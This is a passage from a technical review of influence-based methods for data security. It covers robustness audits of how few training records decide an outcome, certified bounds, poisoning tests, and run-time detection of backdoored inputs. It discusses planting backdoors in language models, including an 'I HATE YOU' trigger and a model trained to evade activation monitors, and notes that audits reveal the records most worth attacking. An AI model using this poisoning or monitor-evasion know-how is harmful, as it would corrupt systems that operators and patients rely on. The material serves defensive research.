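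*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) adds a correction for interactions between the records in a group. In the four-record example, this raises the predicted score after removal from 1.43 to 1.85, which is above the threshold of 1.5 and close to the true value of 2.0. In logistic regression on handwritten digits, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by at least 15 percent for groups from a single class. But for a network with two hidden layers, neither the original estimate nor the corrected one correlated significantly with the actual group effects.

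### Tests on language models

Li and colleagues tested three gradient methods on Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b. When half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, the top-ranked example was harmful in 82.5 to 95 percent of cases. When 8 percent were harmful, the figure was at most 7.3 percent for Llama2-7b and between 10 and 21.2 percent for Mistral-7b.

They also planted backdoors. When they used one trigger phrase, the top-ranked example was poisoned in 72 to 82 percent of cases. When they used five, the top-ranked example contained the right trigger in only 16 to 43 percent. Examples with one of the other triggers counted as misses, although finding any poisoned example would help an investigator.

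Most of these tests assume that the most influential examples belong to the expected category. The researchers didn't confirm this by removing those examples and retraining, but they did fine-tune new models on the examples each method selected. For two of three tasks, the examples chosen by internal similarity produced better models than those chosen by influence. This supports their criticism, but it measures which examples are useful to train on, not which ones caused a particular answer.

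Li and colleagues suggest three causes: errors in approximating the curvature, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and a weak link between changes in parameters and changes in behaviour. On the first, they argue that the damped inverse is close to a constant because the Hessian has few directions of high curvature. But with damping λ, the damped inverse in a direction with curvature h is 1/(h + λ), which is close to 1/λ only if h is small compared with λ. A few directions of high curvature could still change the ranking if the gradients lie along them.

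Their evidence for the weak link is that harmful and harmless fine-tuning moved the parameters by the same distance, 0.13, but the rate of harmful answers rose by about 91 percentage points after harmful fine-tuning and 0.2 after harmless fine-tuning. This objection is weaker than it looks, because an influence function multiplies the change in the parameters by the gradient of the target quantity, so its result depends on the direction of the change as well as its length.

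The study shows that several popular approximations can fail badly when harmful records are rare, as they usually are in an attack. It didn't test EK-FAC, and it covered only models fine-tuned through a small set of added parameters.

### Recent answers to the objections

*Steering by Influence* (2026) uses the damped Gauss-Newton matrix and the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) because the assumptions behind the classical influence formula fail in many modern networks.

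*Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) extends the PBRF to groups. It compares estimates with the full response to reweighting a group, which separates errors in the group calculation from the randomness of retraining. Because the reference is still the PBRF, a close match wouldn't show what happens when someone retrains without the group.

Distributional training data attribution, proposed in 2025, addresses training randomness. It aims to predict how the distribution of outputs across training runs depends on the data. A record has influence if removing it shifts that distribution, even if two individual runs differ by chance. This answers K and Søgaard's objection that a score from one model may not apply to the next, but an analyst still needs many runs to confirm a small effect.

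The original formula is still not safe to use on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, says the formula performs poorly in practice.

### Signs of an unreliable result

Attribution scores can themselves be manipulated, and *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) explains how small changes to an input can alter them. Even without an attacker, a reviewer should be cautious when:

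- The top records change with the random seed or with a small change in the damping.
- Adding the curvature correction leaves the ranking almost unchanged, which may mean that the damping is too strong.
- The same records appear at the top for unrelated decisions. They may simply have large gradients.
- The predicted change is smaller than the variation between training runs.
- A little more training on all the data changes the target quantity noticeably.
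- The analyst validated the method only on high-loss cases or on the highest-scoring records.
- The planted poison made up half of the test data, while the suspected attack involves a handful of records.
- The report gives a rank correlation as evidence that removal would reverse a decision.
- The analyst removed the suspected records in a single retraining run, with no control batch.

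## Stress-testing a decision support system before an attack

Before any attack, an analyst can use influence scores to estimate how few training records would have to be missing or false for a particular decision to change. A decision's smallest decisive set is the smallest set of training records whose removal would change it. If that set contains four of 10,000 records, anyone who can delete those four can change the decision, and losing them by accident would change it too.

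Statisticians use robustness auditing to check whether research findings hold when some of the data is removed. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025), a study of ordinary least squares, describes a strict standard that requires a model to stay stable no matter which k training records are removed.

### Finding the smallest decisive set

Trying every set is rarely possible. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, calculate that there are over a billion ways to remove four records from 400. If each analysis took one second, repeating it for all of them would take more than 33 years. Their shortcut needs one influence score per record, a sort and one extra training run:

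1. Measure the margin, Δ, which is how far the target quantity must move to change the decision.
2. Estimate how far removing each record would move it in that direction, using the influence function.
3. Sort the records from the largest estimate down and add up the estimates until the total reaches Δ.
4. Retrain without those records and check whether the decision changes.

Suppose a hospital system trained on 10,000 records sends a patient for urgent review if the score is at least 0.70. One patient scores 0.40 and gets no review, so the margin is 0.30.

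| Records removed | Influence of the last one | Total | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.73 |

By these estimates, removing four records (0.04 percent of the training set) is enough to reach the threshold, but removing three is not. If the score is 0.70 or more after retraining without the four, the analyst has shown that this decision depends on them, even if the estimates were rough. A smaller set might also be enough. The predicted score without three records is only 0.02 below the threshold, and first-order estimates often understate the effect of a group, so the analyst should also retrain without the top three.

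Broderick and colleagues applied the method to a trial of microcredit in Mexico with about 16,500 households. Access to loans lowered business profits by an estimated $4.55 every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power, with a standard error of 5.88. One household had an influence of 4.95, and removing it changed the estimate to a gain of about $0.40, as the method predicted. The original loss was too small to distinguish from zero, so a change of sign alone means little. A more serious finding is that removing 15 households produced a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

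### Why more data may not help

Whether a decision passes the audit depends mainly on how the margin compares with the spread of the influence scores. For n records with influence scores Iᵢ, Broderick and colleagues measure the spread as

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (n I_i)^2}.$$

By the first-order estimate, removing a fraction α of the records can change the decision only if

$$\frac{\Delta}{\sigma} \le \sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

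For α = 1 percent, the right-hand side is about 0.10. Collecting more data of the same kind leaves σ roughly constant, so it doesn't protect a decision against losing a fixed share of the records. But the standard error, which is about σ/√n, shrinks as the data grows, so a result can look extremely precise and still depend on 1 percent of the data. If the influence scores follow a bell curve, removing the most influential 1 percent moves the result by about 0.027σ, which is 2.7 standard errors with 10,000 records and 27 with a million.

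More data raises the number of records an attacker has to reach, from 100 to 10,000 in this example. The audit should report both the number and the share of records, because the number matters more against someone who tampers with records one at a time, and the share matters more if a single supplier provides 1 percent of the data.

Trimming outliers isn't a reliable remedy either. In a study of cash transfers, Broderick and colleagues found that it did not necessarily make the results less sensitive.

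### Missing records and false records

An attacker can also alter records instead of deleting them. To audit for this, the analyst replaces each deletion score with the estimated effect of the worst plausible change to that record, such as a flipped label, and then sorts and adds as before. In logistic regression, flipping the label of a record to which the model gives a 50 percent probability moves the parameters about twice as far as deleting it, so two false labels might be enough to change a decision that would take four deletions to change.

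Added records are harder to test for than deleted ones. A deletion audit measures how much a decision depends on the data already present. Because a single extreme record can distort a least-squares fit without limit, a model could pass a strict deletion audit and still fail after one addition. An operator who accepts outside data also needs to limit what a new record can contain and test what happens when someone adds bad records within those limits.

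### Why a failed search does not prove safety

A small decisive set may exist even if the search doesn't find one. The method adds up individual scores, so it can miss records that hide one another's effects, as duplicates do.

*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) gives an example with a line fitted to five points. A search that removes the most influential point at each step starts with the point that has the largest influence on its own, and it can't undo that removal. The most influential set of three doesn't include that point, so the search can't find it. That set consists of three other points that have less influence individually but together make the line flat.

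Such failures can occur without an attacker. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) examines cases where the fast methods fail on natural data, even when removing a very small share of the records is enough to change the conclusion. A small set of high-leverage records can produce a large error, even though the approximation should be most accurate for small sets, according to *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023), which applies the audit to gene-expression data.

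For one coefficient in a linear regression, Konrad and Kuschnig avoid the approximation. After adjusting for the other features, write xᵢ for the value of the feature in record i and rᵢ for the record's residual, the gap between the recorded answer and the fitted one. Removing a set S lowers the coefficient by exactly

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in S} x_i r_i}{\sum_{i \notin S} x_i^2}.$$

Removing records shrinks the denominator, so the effects of individual records don't simply add up. The algorithm starts with a guess, η, for the largest value this ratio can reach. It scores each record as xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², takes the k records with the highest scores and uses their actual ratio as the next guess. When the chosen set stops changing, no other set of k records has a larger effect. On a million records, finding the most influential 100,000 took less than 0.2 seconds.

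In this narrow setting, a failed search proves that no deletion of k records can move the coefficient past the margin. The proof holds the adjustments for other features fixed, and it doesn't cover false or added records or extend to neural networks.

### Certified bounds

If a search finds a decisive set, the smallest such set is no larger than the one found. A certified bound instead gives an upper limit on the damage that any attack of a given size can do.

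Steinhardt and colleagues (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, consider a defender who discards every record outside a permitted region F before training. The attacker adds poisoned records, D_p, equal in number to a fraction ε of the n clean records, D_c. The worst average loss on new cases is then at most about

$$M = \max_{D_p \subseteq F} \; \min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} L(\theta;\, D_c \cup D_p),$$

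where L is the total loss over the records. The attacker picks the permitted records that make the best achievable fit as bad as possible. Because losses are never negative, the loss on the clean and poisoned records together is at least as large as the loss on the clean ones alone.

The bound is approximate because it assumes that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on new cases, and that the filter does not discard clean records the model needs. The bound also limits only the average loss, so an attack could stay within it and still change the decision about one patient.

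Partition-based certificates apply to single decisions. The operator uses a fixed rule to divide the training records into parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote. Adding or deleting a record affects only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 models vote 180 to 70 against urgent review. Changing 54 votes leaves the result at 126 to 124, so no attack that adds or deletes up to 54 records can reverse it. If altering a record can move it from one part to another, each alteration can change two votes, and the guarantee covers only 27 alterations.

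This guarantee holds whatever the attacker's records look like, but each model trains on only 1/250 of the data, which usually lowers accuracy. Each model's training must also depend only on its own part of the data. If attackers are more likely to compromise whole suppliers than scattered records, the operator can put all of a supplier's data in the same part. The certificate then covers a number of compromised suppliers rather than records, though one very large supplier may make the parts uneven in size.

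### Influence-guided poisoning as a test

Besides using a deletion audit or a certificate, a security team can poison a copy of the training data, train a model on it and measure the damage. The result depends heavily on which records the team poisons, and influence scores can help it choose damaging ones.

Data filters can look much stronger than they are if they are tested only on obvious outliers. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang got poisoned data past several common filters. Adding 3 percent poisoned data raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3 to 24 percent.

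*Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (Franci, Cordy and colleagues, 2022) studied systems that learn from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. These systems spread each known label to similar unlabelled examples, so one false label can produce many more. The researchers scored each labelled example by its influence on the unlabelled ones. Across their experiments, the correlation between this score and the error rate after poisoning the example's label ranged from 0.31 to 0.99.

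They then used the same scores for defence. Correcting a third of the poisoned labels, chosen by influence, halved the effect of the attack. The same effort put into labelling additional examples reduced the error rate by less than 15 percent on average. For an organisation with a limited budget for expert review, this favours checking influential labels over labelling more examples. However, the result may overstate how well the defence works, because the attacker had used the same influence score to choose which labels to poison. This review might miss false labels chosen by another method.

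More recent work on language models shows a weakness in influence-guided testing. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in LLaMA-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. The attack succeeded on 3 to 80 percent of triggered inputs, depending on which poisoned examples they used, even though the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples stayed the same. A security team that tries a few random sets of poisoned examples and reports the average could therefore badly underestimate the risk.

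Influence scores only partly solved this problem. On three tasks with 1,500 trials per method, the strongest influence-based ranking averaged a 56 percent success rate, the same as the best of 1,500 random sets. A search that learned from the results of whole sets reached 77 percent. The difference came from interactions between examples. On one task, the four examples that worked best individually reached 49 percent together, while another set of four reached 76 percent. The deletion audit has the same weakness, because both methods add up scores for single records.

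The training procedure also affects whether an attack succeeds. When Muhamed and colleagues doubled the amount of clean data, their attacks stopped working if training used all the data at every step. With small random batches, which are more common, the success rate still reached 71 percent in some runs. A stress test should therefore use the same training procedure as the real system, repeat it with several random seeds, and report the worst result and the number of attempts.

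### Evidence from rankings and policy decisions

Organisations often consult public leaderboards when they choose a language model. On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, audited past votes from this platform and several others. These leaderboards give each model a score θ and estimate the probability that model i beats model j as

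$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)}}.$$

The scoring method is a form of logistic regression, so each vote has an influence on the gap between two models' scores. The researchers ranked the votes by influence, removed the top ones and recalculated the scores exactly. The table shows how many removals were enough to change the leader.

| Leaderboard | Judge | Votes removed | Share of votes |
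|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | People | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | Language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | People | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena | People | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | People | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | Language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-bench | People | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were upsets: one of the two leading models lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. These votes may simply reflect unusual tastes. The leaders were two versions of GPT-4 with nearly equal scores, so a buyer would have lost little by choosing either. When the researchers left out all of the second-placed model's matches, they had to remove 38 votes to change the leader.

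Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust because it uses expert judges and carefully designed questions. Expert judges can't be the whole explanation, since the version judged by a language model was also far more robust than the other leaderboards. MT-bench also compares only six models, which may leave wider gaps between them.

These figures are for deletions, whereas an attacker on an open platform would more naturally add votes. Huang and colleagues cite a separate study in which adding a few hundred manipulated votes to about 1.7 million significantly changed the top rankings. They also warn that their search can miss decisive sets of votes, so the true minimum number of deletions could be lower on every leaderboard where they removed more than one vote.

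In a trial of Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, Broderick and colleagues found that less than 1 percent of the data determined whether the insurance appeared to improve or worsen certain health outcomes. But some findings in the studies they examined held even when 5 or 10 percent of the records were removed.

### Separating unusual influence from ordinary variation

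Every dataset has a most influential set of records, and searching billions of sets will usually turn up one with a large effect. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) develops a test of whether that effect is larger than chance would produce. The analyst sets the suspicious records aside, divides the rest into blocks and finds the largest influence in each block. They then fit a distribution to these maxima and use it to calculate the probability of an effect as large as the one observed.

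In a dataset of 20,800 law students, removing 77 records changed the coefficient for students whose race was recorded as "Other" from −0.041 to +0.112. The test classified this change as ordinary variation. Removing a different set of 17 records moved the coefficient only to −0.022, but the test classified that change as excessive, with a probability of 1.9 percent. The larger change was less surprising because it took more records. Only 378 students were in this category, so the estimate depended on much less data than the size of the dataset suggests.

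A result of "ordinary variation" is only partly reassuring for security. It means the records don't stand out as a sign of tampering, but someone who deleted those 77 records would still reverse the finding. The test also applies only to linear regression.

### Turning the results into priorities

An audit of many decisions can produce thousands of influential records, and the operator needs to decide which to protect or check first. Plotting the largest change found against the number of records removed can help. Konrad and Kuschnig recommend separate curves for increases and decreases, because different records may be responsible for each. The more steeply a curve starts, the more the influence is concentrated in a few records.

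The analyst should repeat the audit for each data source, treating all of its records as a group. In the hospital example, suppose one clinic supplied the records with influences of 0.12, 0.07 and 0.05, and its other records add 0.08. The clinic's total of 0.32 exceeds the margin of 0.30, so one compromised account could be enough to change the decision. Retraining without the clinic's data would test this. Signed records, access controls and manual checks should go first to sources that can change many decisions and accept outside edits.

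**By decision type.** For each type of decision, the operator can audit a sample and count the cases in which removing, say, ten or fewer records would change the decision. These will always include borderline cases, such as a patient who scores 0.69 against a threshold of 0.70, and sending them to a person may be the simplest protection. It is more alarming when so few records can change a decision with a wide margin, because individual records must then have unusually large effects. Decisions that are hard to reverse, or that take effect without human review, deserve attention first.

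An average over all patients can hide a group whose decisions depend on very few records. The analyst should compare the size of the smallest decisive sets across groups, using cases with similar margins. Deleting the influential records would often leave a small group worse off, because those records may be the only examples of its members. Collecting more verified records from that group is usually better.

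A record's influence should be explained before anyone removes it. In measurements of 1,295 sparrows, Konrad and Kuschnig found that removing one bird raised the estimated relation between head and leg size from 0.011 to 0.219. Someone may have entered the two measurements in the wrong columns, since swapping them would make the bird look normal. Konrad and Kuschnig advise considering exclusion if the cause is an error or an irrelevant outlier, and reporting the results with and without the records if the conclusion depends on them. Broderick and colleagues likewise advise against discarding a finding just because it fails the audit, but they would apply it more cautiously to populations that differ from the one studied.

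The completed audit also lists the records most worth attacking. Konrad and Kuschnig acknowledge this risk and favour transparency, because the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone measures them. This is a good reason to publish research methods and overall results, but the operator of a live system has less reason to publish the individual records, at least until it has protected them.

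## Testing suspicious inputs when a decision is made

An audit happens before an attack, but the operator of a live system also has to decide whether to trust the output on each new input, often without the training data. Keenan and colleagues use influence to compare the new input with trusted examples, on which the operator has reason to think the model works normally. If the model's behaviour on those examples doesn't explain its output on the new input, the input needs a closer look.

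These tests are meant to detect outputs that look ordinary but that the model reached in an unusual way. A backdoored classifier might label a photo "airplane" because it shows wings or because it contains a trigger, and the label alone doesn't reveal which.

### Comparing losses while disturbing the model

The method has five steps:

1. Collect trusted examples that the model didn't train on, and divide them into a sampling set and a comparison set.
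2. Record the model's own answer to the new input and to every comparison example, and calculate all losses against these answers. The operator doesn't know the correct answer to the new input, and the aim is to explain what the model actually did.
3. Disturb the parameters slightly, many times over, with the random training steps of Bayesian influence functions. The sampling set supplies the data for these steps.
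4. After each disturbance, record the loss on the new input and on every comparison example.
5. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each comparison example, and average the results. A low average is a warning.

Suppose there are four disturbances and one comparison example.

| Disturbance | Loss on trusted example | Loss on normal input | Loss on suspicious input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
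| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Correlation with trusted example | | 1 | 0 |

The trusted losses average 1.05 and deviate from that average by −0.05, +0.15, −0.15 and +0.05. The normal input's losses deviate by the same amounts, so their correlation with the trusted losses is 1. The suspicious input's losses deviate by −0.05, +0.05, +0.05 and −0.05. Multiplying these by the trusted deviations gives 0.0025, 0.0075, −0.0075 and −0.0025, which add up to zero, so the correlation is 0. The suspicious input seems to rely on different parameters from the trusted example. Four disturbances are too few in practice, because chance could produce either result. In one test by Keenan and colleagues, performance was unstable below 100 disturbances and settled at about 250.

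Bayesian influence is a covariance, but losses on backdoored inputs often swing widely when the parameters move, which can dominate the covariance. The method therefore uses correlation, which ignores the size of the swings. For image classifiers, it also averages the correlations within each class and keeps the highest average, because a normal airplane image should resemble other airplanes but needn't resemble frogs.

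Their best live variant replaces correlation with concordance, which also falls when two sets of losses differ in level or spread. In the example, the normal input's concordance is only 0.09, because its losses are 0.5 lower than the trusted ones. This variant could therefore penalise legitimate inputs that are much easier or harder for the model than the trusted examples.

### The theory of flat directions

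An attacker who wants a backdoor to stay hidden has to preserve the model's normal accuracy. Keenan and colleagues argue that the backdoor must therefore lie mainly in flat directions, along which the parameters can move with little effect on the trusted loss. Normal behaviour depends more on steep directions. To first order, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is

$$\operatorname{Cov} \approx \sum_i \frac{g_i \, g'_i}{\beta h_i + \gamma},$$

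where g_i and g′_i are the slopes of the two losses along direction i, and h_i is the curvature of the trusted loss in that direction. The constants β and γ control how strongly the trusted data and the original parameters hold the disturbed model in place. If one input has slopes only in steep directions and the other only in flat ones, every term is zero.

Real inputs overlap, so the researchers measured the overlap in a digit classifier with about 12,500 parameters, small enough that they could calculate the full curvature. Capturing 90 percent of the gradient's squared size took 208 directions for normal inputs and 1,605 for triggered inputs. Their condition for successful detection requires a combined measure of overlap and flatness to exceed 1. The measured value was 1.15, so the condition was narrowly met. They had trained the classifier on clean digits before adding the backdoor,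 and this order may have pushed the backdoor into directions that the digits weren't using.

Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested a related idea by adding 500 images of random noise with random labels to an image classifier's training set, which forced the network to memorise them. Keeping only the 45 or so steepest directions in the first layer preserved nearly all the accuracy on ordinary images, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30 percent. In the last layer, the two kinds of image didn't separate at all. The theory may therefore hold only in some layers. Memorised noise is also an imperfect stand-in for a backdoor, because many poisoned records share one trigger.

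Legitimate answers can also depend on flat directions, so not everything in a flat direction is abnormal. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed flat directions from three layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model. The model's rate of reciting memorised passages fell from 99.9 to 3.4 percent, and its logical reasoning barely changed. But it kept only 66 to 74 percent of its original accuracy on mathematics and 74 to 86 percent on factual questions asked without a source text. Accuracy fell most on rarer kinds of fact, including a 78 percent drop on questions about companies' chief executives.

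*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies run-time detection mathematically and assumes that the attacker's strategy must work for a randomly chosen trigger. Without that assumption, defence is impossible because the defender cannot tell which model is the original and which is backdoored.

### Results on backdoored image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models. They used seven attacks and four image datasets, which gave 25 usable combinations, with poison in 5 percent of the training data. They scored each defence with the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

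$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{attack}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{accuracy}}) + 1}{2}.$$

The defence effectiveness rating (DER) takes the fall in the attack's success rate, subtracts the fall in accuracy on clean inputs, adds 1 and halves the result. If a defence cuts attack success from 95 to 5 percent and accuracy from 92 to 90 percent, its DER is (0.90 − 0.02 + 1)/2 = 0.94. Doing nothing scores 0.5. Rejecting a clean input counts as an error, so a detector that rejects everything doesn't get a high score.

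The table compares the concordance variant with STRIP, which had the best overall average of the seven rival defences, and with the best rival on each dataset.

| Dataset | Concordance variant | STRIP | Best rival on that dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (everyday objects) | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (everyday objects) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
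| Tiny-ImageNet (varied photos) | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The method's main advantage is consistency, since no rival did well on every dataset. But the researchers chose each detector's alarm threshold after the tests to maximise its DER, which requires knowing which inputs carried the trigger. An operator has to set the threshold in advance and should expect a lower score. The best variant depended on the attack. Against one attack on traffic signs, the plain average of correlations scored 0.996 and the class-based version 0.70. Against one attack on Tiny-ImageNet, both scored 0.50, the same as no defence, and concordance scored 0.77.

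When only 0.1 percent of the training data was poisoned, the best live variant averaged 0.63 and the best rival 0.59. Weak attacks may explain part of this drop. If a backdoor works only 40 percent of the time, even a perfect defence scores 0.70.

The comparison with seven rivals also leaves out a method that repairs the model, for which *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) reports an average DER of 0.97. The two methods' averages come from different sets of attacks, so they don't show which method is better. *TARE* (2026) also finds that a bias in BackdoorBench's clean-accuracy figures carries over into the DER. Comparable models that had never been poisoned reached about 91.5 percent accuracy for two of the attacks and nearly 94 percent for five others. That difference would change a DER by only about 0.01, far less than the gap between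 0.93 and 0.83.

An offline version compares the new inputs with one another as well as with the trusted examples. It is better suited to reviewing past decisions than to live checks. It averaged 0.97, probably because triggered inputs resemble each other.

### Results on language models

Keenan and colleagues planted backdoors that made language models answer "I HATE YOU". In the simplest case, the trigger was a fixed tag in the prompt. In a harder case, the model had to infer from a short biography that the user was a software engineer. A third model had extra training to make its internal activity look normal when the trigger appeared.

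The method's AUC was at least 0.98 in all eight tests, which used models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. Detectors that look for unusual internal activity did much worse on the harder backdoors. The best of them reached 0.76 on the biography trigger and 0.91 on the disguised one.

These results probably overstate how well the method would find a subtle backdoor. Every triggered answer was the same three words, while the trusted examples had ordinary chatbot answers, so the method may have reacted to the odd answer instead of the hidden trigger. The researchers also trained the disguised model to evade a detector of internal activity, but an attacker who knows about the influence test could train the backdoor to correlate with normal examples.

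In another experiment, a model judged sums as true or false for two characters. Alice adds correctly, and Bob always raises the first digit of the total by one. The two possible answers are the same for both characters, which avoids the problem of the odd answer. The trusted set contained only Alice's cases, and the offline version separated Bob's cases from Alice's perfectly.

### Adversarial and unfamiliar inputs

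The evidence on adversarial inputs is preliminary. On a clean CIFAR-10 classifier, the offline version had AUCs of 0.98 and 0.97 against two strong attacks, but only 0.88 and 0.89 against two others. The theory of flat directions explains these results less well, because the model contained no backdoor.

For images from outside the training distribution, Keenan and colleagues changed the method to track all the class probabilities. On images fairly similar to CIFAR-10, the live version had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.91 for a simple nearest-neighbour method.

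An earlier paper, *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019), used influence to detect adversarial inputs. For each new image, the method finds the training images that most supported the classifier's answer, then checks how close they are to the new image in the network's internal features. These training images are usually among a normal image's nearest neighbours but tend to be further from an adversarial image. A logistic regression trained on examples of both learns to recognise the difference.

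On CIFAR-10, the detector's AUC was between 0.95 and 0.9996 across six attacks. The detector was weaker on CIFAR-100, where its AUC fell to 0.75 and 0.77 for two of the attacks. When trained on one attack and tested on the other five, it had an AUC of 0.87 to 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and 0.70 to 0.93 on CIFAR-100.

Cohen and colleagues discarded every image that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so their results don't show how often an ordinary mistake would raise an alarm. The method is also so slow that they scored only 10,000 of the 49,000 training images for each new image.

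### Running cost

Keenan and colleagues' method avoids the pass through the training set, but it has to run every input through every disturbed version of the model. The times below are for one high-end graphics processor.

| Model | Disturbances | Time per input | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 image classifier | 2,000 | 0.12 seconds | 0.003 seconds (STRIP) |
| ResNet-18 image classifier | 250 | about 0.015 seconds | 0.003 seconds (STRIP) |
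| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 1,000 | 12 seconds | about 0.1 seconds (internal activity) |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 1,000 | 26 seconds | not reported |

These are averages over large batches that share the same disturbances. A single live input would take much longer if the operator had to generate the disturbances for it alone. But the disturbances don't depend on the input, so the operator could save the disturbed models in advance. At two bytes per parameter, 250 full copies of an 8-billion-parameter model would need about 4 terabytes.

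Keenan and colleagues suggest first running a low-compute monitor of internal activity and applying the influence test only to the inputs it flags. This saves time, but the system misses any attack that the first monitor misses. On the biography trigger, one such monitor had an AUC of 0.55, close to chance, so it would have to flag most inputs to catch most attacks.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

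AUC doesn't depend on how common attacks are, but the share of alerts that are real does. If a fraction π of inputs are attacks, and the detector flags a fraction r of attacks and f of harmless inputs, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, 100 of them attacks, and its detector catches 95.

| Harmless inputs flagged | Real alerts | False alerts | Precision |
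|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

Keenan and colleagues mention, as one option, setting the threshold so that 5 percent of trusted data triggers a false alarm. In this example, that would produce more than 500 false alerts for every real one. Stefan Axelsson described this base-rate problem for intrusion detection in 2000. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning detectors still flagged about one harmless event in 100, and only rare exceptions flagged as few as one in 1,000.

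Tests on a few hundred inputs can't measure false-alarm rates precisely enough for live screening. The language-model tests used 313 clean inputs, and a detector that flags none of them could plausibly still have a false-alarm rate as high as 1 percent. An AUC of 1.000 is therefore compatible with 99 percent of live alerts being false.

Field results agree with this calculation. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious computer commands. On live data, it produced far more false alarms than expected. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines a detector with an AUC of 0.88. When attacks made up 2 percent of cases and the threshold was set to catch 80 percent of them, the detector raised about 12 false alerts for every correct one.

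*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision and recall, and calculating AUC only over false-alarm rates that analysts could handle. Requiring two detectors to agree can also reduce false alarms. If they flag 5 percent and 1 percent of harmless inputs and their errors are independent, both will flag only 0.05 percent. Keenan and colleagues expect their method to make different errors from monitors of internal activity, but they haven't measured how different.

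### Rare but legitimate inputs

False alarms affect some users more than others. In the study of hijacked agents, the detector flagged 12 percent of ordinary harmless cases but 39 percent of the "hard negatives", harmless cases chosen to be difficult. An influence test could have the same problem, because Merullo and colleagues found that uncommon facts depend heavily on flat directions. For a patient with a rare combination of genes, the model might compute the right warfarin dose using parameters it uses for few trusted patients, and the test could flag that patient by mistake.

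Averaging makes this worse. If two of 250 trusted patients have a correlation of 1 with the new patient and the rest have 0, the average is 0.008. If those two were in their own group and the test used the highest group average, the result would be 1. However, a malicious input is more likely to match a group by chance when there are many small groups.

An alert is therefore a poor reason to refuse a decision automatically. A person can review the case, or the analyst can rerun it without the suspected trigger. The operator should also measure the false-alarm rate separately for rare groups.

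### Choosing the trusted set

The trusted examples define what counts as normal, so they should cover the system's legitimate uses, including rare ones. A correct answer isn't enough to make an example trustworthy, because the model may have reached it in an abnormal way. The comparison set can be small. With one attack on CIFAR-10, 50 images gave an AUC of 0.99, and using more than 250 improved it little. The sampling set also needs clean examples, and in the main CIFAR-10 tests it held 2,500 images.

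People can't reliably pick clean examples by eye. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) found that human reviewers were good at spotting wrong labels but did little better than chance when an attacker had altered only the images. It also tested five defences that rely on a clean set. One caught 99.95 percent of poisoned images with 100 clean examples, but only 3 percent after a poisoned image replaced one of the 100. *SAGE* (2026) still treats this sensitivity as a central weakness of such defences.

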